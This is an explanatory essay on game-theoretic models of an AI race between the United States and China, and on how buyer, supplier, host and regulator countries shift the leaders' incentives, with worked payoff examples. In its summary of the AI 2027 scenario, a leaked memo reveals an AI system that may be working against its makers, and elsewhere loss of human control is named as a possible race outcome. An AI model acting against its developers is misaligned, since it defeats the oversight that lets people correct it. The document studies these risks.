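# Two-player models of the AI race and what third countries actually do

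## Two-player models of the AI race and what they assume about other countries

An AI race is a competition between governments or companies to be first to build a very capable AI system. Most writing on the subject starts from the worry that a competitor can move faster by cutting its safety investment, the money, time or speed it gives up to lower the risk of an AI disaster. Researchers often study this trade-off with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of their models have two players, usually the United States and China.

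In a two-player race model, two rivals, called the leaders, choose between speed and safety. Every other state is a third country, which either does not appear in the model or follows one of the leaders. There are more than 190 third countries, including suppliers of chips and chip-making machines, large markets for AI products and several states with nuclear weapons. Whether their absence matters depends on how the models work.

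### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest race model is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, each government chooses Safe (developing AI slowly and with precautions) or Fast (skipping precautions to get there first). The table gives the results in arbitrary units, with the American result before the Chinese one.

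| | China plays Safe | China plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States plays Safe | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States plays Fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China plays Safe, the United States gets 3 from Safe and 4 from Fast. If China plays Fast, the United States gets 1 from Safe and 2 from Fast. Fast is better by one unit either way, so an American government that cares only about its own result picks Fast. The Chinese government faces the same payoffs and also picks Fast. Both get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both played Safe. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

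The model's conclusion depends only on the order of the numbers. If the 4 becomes 2.5, winning a reckless race is worth less than a safe draw, and a government that expects its rival to play Safe does best to play Safe too. A government that expects Fast still plays Fast, so the game now has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on trust. Much of the recent dispute between modellers is about whether winning a reckless race really has the highest payoff.

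The model's eight payoffs count only what happens to the two leaders, and no one else can change them, for instance by refusing to sell chips to a government that plays Fast.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

A choice between two levels of safety is crude, since a developer can test a system a little less or a lot less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treats safety as a continuous variable and calculates how much of it competitors would give up. Much of the later work starts from this report.

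In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

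A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 0 does not mind who wins and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, the capability gaps between teams are mostly too wide for a team to close by doing so.

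The paper begins with the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It describes this as close to the actual state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a very small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win pays it s on average and a rival's win pays it s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The gain from the cut is ε × se/μ.
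- When it does win, a disaster is now more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so the loss from the cut is ε/n.

Each team keeps cutting safety while the gain exceeds the loss. It stops where se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ ≥ en, cutting safety never brings a net gain, so every team chooses complete safety, s = 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5 and therefore a disaster risk of 0.5. If both teams start at a safety level of 0.9, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so both teams cut. At 0.5 the gain has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. Each team now wins half the time and meets with disaster in half of its wins, for an expected result of 0.25. As in a prisoner's dilemma, but with a continuous range of choices, both do worse than if they had kept to complete safety, when each would have expected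 0.5.

Enmity and information both move the result. The authors' formulas give these disaster risks for two teams when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Every team knows every capability | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Halving the enmity removes the risk in the top row. Risk increases when teams know about capabilities, which the paper describes as surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it needs only enough of a margin to make undercutting pointless for the runner-up. Its safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner builds its AI at a safety level of 0.3.

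The model allows for more than two teams, and adding teams usually increases the danger. But a country can enter the model only as another racer, with its capability drawn from the same range as everyone else's and the same enmity towards every other team. The paper mentions unequal enmities as a possible refinement but does not develop it. A country with no AI developer has no capability (c) or safety level (s), so the calculation leaves it out, even if it makes the chips that all the teams use.

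### Recent two-player models

Later modellers have mostly kept two players and disagreed about the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They first model that view as a prisoner's dilemma close to the one above. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 each, because racing raises the chance of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate a loser able to steal the model, copy it or sabotage the data centre. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. A state that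 is sure its rival will race still has a reason to race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to do so.

Katzke and Futerman had reached a similar result in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which describes the race as a trust dilemma, the game with two stable outcomes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the American research organisation RAND also reached a similar result. In their two-player model, restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from a misaligned AGI is larger than the advantage of being first.

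Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify that threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the two states and on how uncertain the technology is.

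For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and little uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does and races if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever its rival does. With W = 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. So a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but on these figures a state will pause alone only if it regards a catastrophe as several times worse than victory is good. When the states are unevenly matched, the stronger one may also pause while the weaker one races to overtake it.

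*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much gloomier result. In Tan's game the race is already under way, each player decides when to deploy, and a catastrophe would strike both players, whoever caused it. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000 and a rushed deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, a player expects to lose 200 whether it deploys first or waits while the rival deploys. Because this expected loss is the same either way, only the prize affects the choice, and the prize goes to whoever deploys first. Tan calls the range of conditions in which both players deploy although they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the model, a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race either, but making the developer liable for the damage or sharing the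 prize could.

Tan disagrees with Roussel's group about whether fear of catastrophe can slow a race, because their models differ on what a player's own restraint achieves. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses and still wins has removed the danger, so a larger C is a reason to pause. In Tan's, the rival's deployment will expose everyone anyway, so a player gains nothing by holding back. That result depends heavily on the rival being certain to go ahead, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject. Tan also sets the social cost of ruin at twice the cost to one player, because the game has two players, so the total leaves out losses in every other country.

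*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The paper came after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

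The companies race when the risk of disaster from racing is low and slow down without government involvement when it is high. In between, either can happen. Suppose that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies raced, and that safety knowledge advances at half the racing speed. Keeping pace with safety then gives up growth of 5 per cent a year, so joint restraint is better for both companies once the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5 per cent. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given. Increasing that speed may be the only way for third countries to influence the outcome in this model, since faster safety progress favours restraint and a government with no AI company of its own can still fund safety research.

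The modellers are fairly open about the limits of using two players. Fudenberg and Koh write in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues call two players a legitimate simplification for now, list a version with more players as future work, and expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses a proposal under which states would sabotage each other's superintelligence projects. It says that the logic holds for "any pair of rival countries" and uses the United States and China for simplicity. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site Kritik Bakış, sorts possible futures by whether China is racing, and concedes that the scheme would need to change if other actors emerged. All of these concessions are about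 additional racers and leave out countries that supply, buy from or regulate the racers.

### Scenarios and the "Vassal's Wager"

Written scenarios can include other countries, because writing one means specifying who does what and when. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month.

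AI 2027 does include other states. In May 2027 America's allies are "out of the loop". OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British are told nothing. In August the US gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to one model to build goodwill. In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The American committee in charge then hears arguments about the evidence in the memo and DeepCent being two months behind, and votes on whether to keep using the system. The story splits at this vote into an ending where the race continues and one where it slows. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown to public pressure and the committee's own fears, and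 the summits have no effect. In the slowdown ending Russia hints at countermeasures, some European leaders call for their own AI effort but lack the means to carry it out, and the Middle East, Africa and South America watch and recognise "their growing irrelevance".

Some details of the scenario also fit poorly with a two-player race. By August 2027, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10 per cent. That leaves 20 per cent for everyone else, the same share as OpenBrain has. More than 80 per cent of American AI chips still come from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Yet in the plot, Taiwan matters mainly as a place that China might invade, and hardly as a supplier that could set its own terms.

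The same team's 2026 plan for avoiding such a race, Plan A, still puts the two leading countries first, beginning with a verified agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling the chips would be feasible because the companies and factories are all in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Third countries could thus join only after the United States and China had settled the terms.

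In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Amadori and co-authors ask directly what third countries would do. If no international arrangement prevents the development of dangerous AI, they expect the superpowers to race for a system that gives an overwhelming advantage over everyone. They expect this race to lead to one of three outcomes: one superpower wins permanent dominance, a state that is falling behind attacks to prevent this, or humans lose control of the AI.

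They then consider the options of middle powers, states too weak to compete in the race but with some influence of their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by refusing to supply it, but the authors think a superpower would build its own supply chain within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the authors do not expect this to deter reliably, because the threat would be vague about what triggers it and could not be carried out gradually. The remaining strategy, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins.

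They think the wager is a poor one. For it to succeed, the patron has to reach overwhelming AI capability first, keep control of the AI, avoid war with its rivals, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions had an even chance, independently of the others, the wager would succeed one time in sixteen. They also forecast only that middle powers "may resort to" it, and their follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, sets out a joint alternative.

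Other authors expect third countries to do more. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) presents a non-mathematical model in which AI becomes an instrument of national power, so more nations try to gain control of their own AI. In one of the scenarios in Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, Europe builds on open-source systems and gains ground while American investment stalls. But in that scenario AI reaches technical limits, so it does not contradict the bleaker forecasts, which assume rapid progress.

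Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's make no forecasts about third countries, so a government that buys AI from both leaders doesn't contradict them. It does raise the question of whether their conclusions about safety still hold once the models include such governments. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect third countries to protest without effect, while Amadori and colleagues think they may well align with a single patron. What governments actually do can prove these two forecasts wrong.

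### The ninety per cent argument

In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two players on the grounds that, although the world has many powers, the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence requires are immensely concentrated. Figures on computing power support this. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, which together make about 90 per cent. GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. In August 2026, a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models showed that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable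 ones of their time.

Two-player models work well for asking who could build the first superintelligence. A country with one or two per cent of the world's AI chips is not going to beat OpenAI or DeepSeek, so a model of that race loses little by leaving it out as a competitor. Such countries may not manage to catch up even in part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that middle AI powers want an advantage in some part of the technology, such as chips, energy or data centres, so as to depend less on Washington and Beijing, but doubts whether this is more than a "pipe dream".

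The argument is a weaker reason for ignoring third countries altogether. Epoch's shares measure where the machines are, not who made the chips, who supplied the equipment to make them, or whose customers pay for the data centres. A government can use any of these to affect the leaders' choices without training a model. Amadori and co-authors accept this for Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but reply that the leverage will last only a few years. That may be true, but the race they describe might also be over in a few years.

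### Middle powers, hedging, bandwagoning and regulatory arbitrage

Scholars of international relations have long studied how weaker states behave between stronger ones, and their terms describe the choices that the race models leave out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the literature has no settled definition of a middle power, though authors typically look at material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in international institutions and how a state describes itself. Lists of AI middle powers differ accordingly. The Council on Foreign Relations names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, while AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* includes Canada. A workable definition for AI is a third country with no frontier developer of its own but enough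 market, industrial or diplomatic weight to affect the leaders.

Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger power, or the likely winner, for protection or profit. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), used the word for aligning with the state that poses the danger, in the hope of being spared. Its opposite is balancing, or joining others against that state. Walt found balancing much more common in the Middle Eastern alliances he studied, though he thought weak states were more likely to bandwagon when they had no useful allies. Randall Schweller replied in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994) that states also join the stronger side when nothing threatens them, because they want a share of the gains.

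In the Vassal's Wager, a country bandwagons mainly for protection. Walt's finding is evidence against this as a general forecast, but his exception might well cover middle powers, which according to Amadori have nobody else to turn to.

Hedging means keeping ties to both leaders, or building a fallback, to avoid depending on either. Cheng-Chwee Kuik developed the idea in "The Essence of Hedging" (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. He described states that pursue several policies with opposite effects at once, because the stakes are high and they cannot tell how the contest will end. A hedging government accepts a smaller gain from the winner to limit its loss if it misjudges who will win.

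Bandwagoning and hedging can look alike. A government that buys American chips may have picked a side, or it may be using the best supplier while keeping another in reserve. The terms of the deal help distinguish the two. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, counts the United Arab Emirates as aligned with the United States, but stresses how much Abu Dhabi obtained in return and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

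The concept of regulatory arbitrage comes from finance and law, not from the study of alliances. A company practises it by moving an activity to a place with looser rules, and a government invites it by offering such rules to attract business. The two-player models above cannot represent it because they treat each leader as a single actor that gets whatever level of safety it chooses. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and point out that a state's policy results from many smaller contests inside the country. Once the state and its developers are separate actors, a government can set a high safety standard and developers can still work below it abroad, provided that a third country is willing to host them.

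## What changes when third countries enter the model

The easiest way to add a country to a race model is to treat it as another racer. Several models allow this, and in most of them an extra racer makes the race more dangerous. But few countries have the computing power to enter the race. Most buy AI, supply parts for it, host data centres or write rules for it, and in these roles they can push the leaders towards either speed or safety.

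### A third racer in the Armstrong model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams with enmity e face a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(en) when none of them knows any team's capability. With μ = 1 and e = 1, adding a third team raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.67. Each team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in three, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI less safe, while the gain from getting ahead stays the same.

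The table sets the risks for three teams beside those for two, all with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, three teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Every team knows every capability | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

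Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. In the top row, the formula depends on e and n only through their product. Adding a third team therefore raises the risk as much as a 50 per cent rise in enmity, while halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. In this model, a country could reduce the risk more by making the leaders less hostile to each other, for instance by hosting talks or a joint project, than it would increase the risk by joining the race.

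The model probably overstates the harm a typical newcomer would do, because it draws every team's capability from the same range. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team only has to worry about the runner-up, so a team known to be third does not affect the winner's safety. The rise from 0.67 to 0.75 in the bottom row comes entirely from the chance that the newcomer is first or second.

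A third team can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.7 per cent with three. In this setting, only a team that knows it is weak gives up any safety, and the most capable team always wins.

- With two teams, a team cuts safety if its capability is below 2 on the scale from 0 to 10. The winner is unsafe only if both teams are that weak, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The average disaster risk in those cases is one in three, which gives 1.3 per cent overall.
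- With three teams, competition is stiffer and a team cuts safety if its capability is below 3. But now all three have to be that weak, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time. The average disaster risk in those cases is one in four, which gives 0.7 per cent overall.

This exception is narrow. At an enmity of 1, a third team helps only if μ is above about 5, and adding many more teams raises the risk again. With eight teams at μ = 10, the risk is 1.9 per cent. The exception also disappears if the teams can see each other's capabilities, since a third team then raises the risk at μ = 10 from about 10 to 14 per cent. AI companies sell access to their models, so rivals can test released models but not those still in development. The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, and says that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

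### Models with many developers

Other modellers have also included more than two players. Tan accepts that smaller states and private companies may join the real race, but adds them only as further racers. Tan argues that even with these extra racers, fear of catastrophe does not slow the race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among any number of companies, with a worked example of three. Each company decides what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all of them. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a fraction of the danger it adds. With more companies, that fraction is smaller, so each races harder.

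In the example, the three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research shares, they would take 69 months. The chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the rule. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months from another group's worked example. The difference between the race and the rule is more informative than any single figure. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

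The effect of adding companies depends on whether each one adds danger of its own. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many companies there are, each company speeds up when another joins. If each company adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Either way, a third country that sets up its own frontier developer makes matters worse.

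In Gan's model, computing power that serves customers is not available for research, but the companies' final payoffs do not include customers. The model therefore does not count the money from customers that would give a company a reason to move chips away from the race.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than calculating their best one, to find which strategy spreads. In each round a developer plays Safe, or it plays Unsafe and moves s times as fast. An Unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round.

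If all developers play Unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast as if all play Safe, but they keep it with probability 1 − p. With s = 1.5, developers as a group do better playing Safe when p is above 0.33. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of developers, because equally fast developers share the prize equally either way.

The number of developers does affect which strategy spreads. Roughly, a developer compares its average result under each strategy without knowing how many of its rivals are Unsafe. A Safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every rival is Safe too. With two developers, Safe spreads only if p is above 0.78. The formula gives a threshold of 0.88 with three developers and 0.94 with five. When p is between 0.33 and the threshold, everyone would be better off if all developers were Safe, but Unsafe takes over. The paper calls this range the dilemma zone.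 It grows with each added developer, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe developer that wins.

### Experiments on races

All of this is theory, and there is less experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the two-player version into an online game. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whatever the other company did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, but its Unsafe choices added to its risk of losing everything. The researchers capped this risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups.

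The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the cap was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's last move was the most robust predictor. Among players who were tied and had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These are associations in a short game between strangers. If they hold for real developers, one reckless newcomer could change the behaviour of everyone watching it.

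The experiment had no third player. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did include races with three to five players, but the players were language models. In the two-player game, the average rate of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The larger races covered two models and 6,120 decisions, with these results:

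| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

The rate of Unsafe choices does not rise steadily with the number of players, although the theory suggests it should. This is weak evidence against the theory, because adding players also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompts. With three players, a round of all-Safe play earns each player 0.33 units, while with five each loses 0.2. It is also unclear how well small language models follow the game. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Telling the models to behave like a risk-taker or a cautious person changed their choices far more than the number of players did.

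### Countries that buy AI

A country that buys AI can affect the leaders without competing with them, because they want its money. It rewards speed or safety depending on how it spends that money.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any published model. In the two-player matrix, Fast earns each leader one unit more than Safe, whatever its rival does. The example adds third countries whose AI purchases are worth m = 3 units in total. A share q of this market buys only from suppliers that pass a safety test, which a Safe leader passes and a Fast leader fails. The rest buys from the faster supplier. Suppliers that are equal split the sales.

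- If both leaders play Safe, each gets 3 from the original matrix and half the market, which makes 4.5.
- If one plays Safe and the other Fast, the Safe leader gets 1 + 3q and the Fast leader gets 4 + 3(1 − q).
- If both play Fast, the buyers who insist on the test buy nothing. Each leader gets 2 + 1.5(1 − q).

Safe is the best reply to a Fast rival when 1 + 3q is at least 2 + 1.5(1 − q), which requires q to be at least 0.56. It is the best reply to a Safe rival when 4.5 is at least 4 + 3(1 − q), which requires q to be at least 0.83. The table shows the payoffs for a few values of q.

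| Share of the market that insists on the test | Both Safe | One Safe, one Fast (Safe leader, Fast leader) | Both Fast | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 each | 1, 7 | 3.5 each | Both Fast |
| 0.5 | 4.5 each | 2.5, 5.5 | 2.75 each | Both Fast |
| 0.7 | 4.5 each | 3.1, 4.9 | 2.45 each | One Safe, one Fast |
| 0.9 | 4.5 each | 3.7, 4.3 | 2.15 each | Both Safe |

At 0.7, one leader serves the buyers who want a tested product, and the other keeps racing. This may not make a disaster any less likely, because in the Armstrong model only the winner's safety counts, and the winner here would probably be the leader that plays Fast. A safety-conscious market may therefore do little to improve the result until it is very large.

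For a market of size m, Safe is the best reply to Safe when q is at least 1/2 + 1/m. If m is below 2, this threshold is above 1, so Safe is not the best reply to Safe even if every buyer insists on the test. The market must be worth at least 2 because a leader in the matrix gains 1 by racing ahead of a Safe rival, and the market has to be worth at least twice that gain. If a government believes that winning the race would bring lasting dominance, no export market will outweigh the gain, but if it expects a temporary commercial lead, foreign customers could matter a great deal.

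The model of Han and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It includes a chance that someone detects a developer's unsafe work, in which case nobody uses its products in that round and it earns nothing from them. In a long race, income from each round matters more than the final prize. With the paper's standard values, its formulas imply that a consistently safe developer then does better than a consistently unsafe one if detection happens in about half of all rounds, even when unsafe work never causes a setback. In a short race, the prize is so large that detection doesn't affect this comparison. The paper also warns that monitoring can hold back useful innovation in a long race with few setbacks, although it measures welfare only by what the developers earn.

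The market in the example also has to act together. Suppose it consists of ten countries of equal size, and both leaders play Safe only if at least nine of them insist on the test. A country that insists alone gives up the faster product and changes nothing, so each has a reason to leave the effort to the others.

The test also has to be reliable. Suppose every buyer insists on it, and a Fast leader that passes shares the market equally with a Safe rival. Fast is still the better reply to Safe if the Fast leader passes more than one time in three.

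### How hedging and bandwagoning change the incentives

Most governments do not buy AI on the basis of a safety test. The same example shows how other kinds of behaviour affect the leaders. The table gives how many units a leader gains by switching from Safe to Fast. A negative number means the leader does better to stay Safe.

| What third countries do | Gain from Fast against a Safe rival | Gain from Fast against a Fast rival |
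|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing (the two-player matrix) | 1 | 1 |
| Buy equally from both, whatever they do | 1 | 1 |
| Buy from one chosen patron, whatever it does | 1 | 1 |
| Buy from whichever leader is faster | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 per cent insist on the safety test | 0.4 | −0.65 |
| 90 per cent insist on the safety test | −0.2 | −1.55 |

A country that hedges by always splitting its purchases evenly does not change the leaders' choices. It adds 1.5 units to each leader's payoff in every situation, so Fast is still one unit better. Hedging affects safety only if the country is prepared to move its business when a leader behaves badly.

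The effect of bandwagoning on the race depends on whether a country has already chosen a side. A country tied to one patron, as in the Vassal's Wager, pays that patron the same amount whether or not the patron races, so its choice doesn't change the race. A country that waits to see who is ahead and then joins the winner raises the gain from Fast from 1 to 2.5, because its money becomes part of the prize. Schweller calls this bandwagoning for profit, and it is the clearest case in which leaving third countries out of the model makes a race look less dangerous than it is.

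These results depend on what the leaders expect when they choose. If a country announces a safety test but the leaders believe it will buy the best product anyway, they will act as if q were zero. A government that has already signed a long contract for a leader's AI may find it hard to convince them otherwise.

### Suppliers, hosts and rule-makers

A country that supplies chips or chip-making equipment can influence the leaders more directly. In the matrix, it would have to lower the payoff from Fast by more than 1 unit, for example by refusing to sell to a leader that skips precautions. Both leaders would then do best to play Safe. One supplier could do this alone if the leaders had nowhere else to buy, but it would lose sales. The refusal would also have to depend on safety. If a supplier cuts off one leader because of an alliance, regardless of what that leader does about safety, neither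 leader has a new reason to be careful.

Regulation also works like a cost. Suppose each leader's government fines developers 1.5 units for playing Fast. Against a Safe rival, a developer now earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by playing Fast and 3 by playing Safe. Against a Fast rival, it earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by playing Fast and 1 by playing Safe. Safe is the better choice in both cases.

If a third country offers to host the developers without fining them, and moving costs less than 1 unit, a developer does better by relocating and playing Fast than by staying and playing Safe. At a moving cost of 0.8, for instance, it earns 3.2 against a Safe rival, compared with 3 for staying. The fine no longer deters developers that can move, and raising it does not help, because those that leave don't pay it. The host can also induce a move by subsidizing it. If relocating costs 1.2 units and the host offers cheap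 electricity or tax breaks worth 0.3, the developer's net cost falls to 0.9 and it leaves.

The example suggests that developers can more easily escape a rule based on where they work than one based on where they sell. A developer that moves to avoid a fine at home still has to pass the test in a market that requires one. A country with a large market can therefore resist regulatory arbitrage better than the developer's home government can, as long as developers care enough about selling there. This is only an inference from a very simple model, which leaves out, for example, a developer that has no interest in foreign customers because it uses its AI to do research or to trade on financial markets.

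### Why smaller countries insulate themselves

The leaders can also put pressure on third countries, and how those countries respond affects how much influence they keep. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this. Its main example is payment systems and other financial services, but the argument applies to any product that becomes more useful or cheaper as more people use it.

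The model has one dominant power, which the economists call the hegemon, and many smaller countries. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Each government decides how far its companies may rely on the hegemon's service, and how much to support a domestic alternative.
2. The hegemon makes demands on foreign companies, such as payments or changes in what they buy. Those that refuse lose access.
3. The companies accept or refuse, and then production takes place.

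The hegemon's power over a company is the difference between what the company earns with access to the hegemon's service and what it would earn without it. The hegemon can demand anything up to that amount, because accepting leaves the company no worse off than losing access. So the smaller country ends up with only what it would have had without the hegemon, however good the service is, and it can do better only by improving that fallback.

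An example with invented numbers shows why this leads countries to withdraw. Suppose that using a foreign payment system is worth 10 units to a country, while its own system is worth 6 if the country keeps using it and 4 if the country lets it decline. If the country relies on the foreign system, its own declines, so the hegemon can demand up to 6 units and leave the country with 4. If the country keeps using its own system, it gets 6 and the hegemon gets nothing. The country therefore withdraws, even though the foreign system is much better.

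Each country that withdraws also harms the remaining users, because a payment system is worth less when fewer people use it. They then have less reason to stay, which the economists call a "fragmentation doom loop". In their basic model, every country bans the hegemon's service completely, and all of them end up worse off than in a world where nobody could use coercion. They describe this result as extreme, and their more general version has only a tendency in that direction.

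The hegemon can gain by limiting its own power. In the example, suppose it promises never to take more than 2 units, and the country believes it. Using the foreign system then leaves the country with 8 units, more than the 6 it would have alone, and the hegemon gets 2 instead of nothing. The economists prove that the hegemon in their model also does better by committing to take a small enough share of the value its service creates. They suggest that international organisations can provide this commitment, because rules that bind the dominant country also give others a reason to stay in its network.

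The theory does not explain how a hegemon makes such a promise credible. A government can break its word when circumstances change, and the economists think both the United States and China have become less committed to earlier rules. The withdrawal of American AI models from foreign users in June 2026 made losing access a practical concern.

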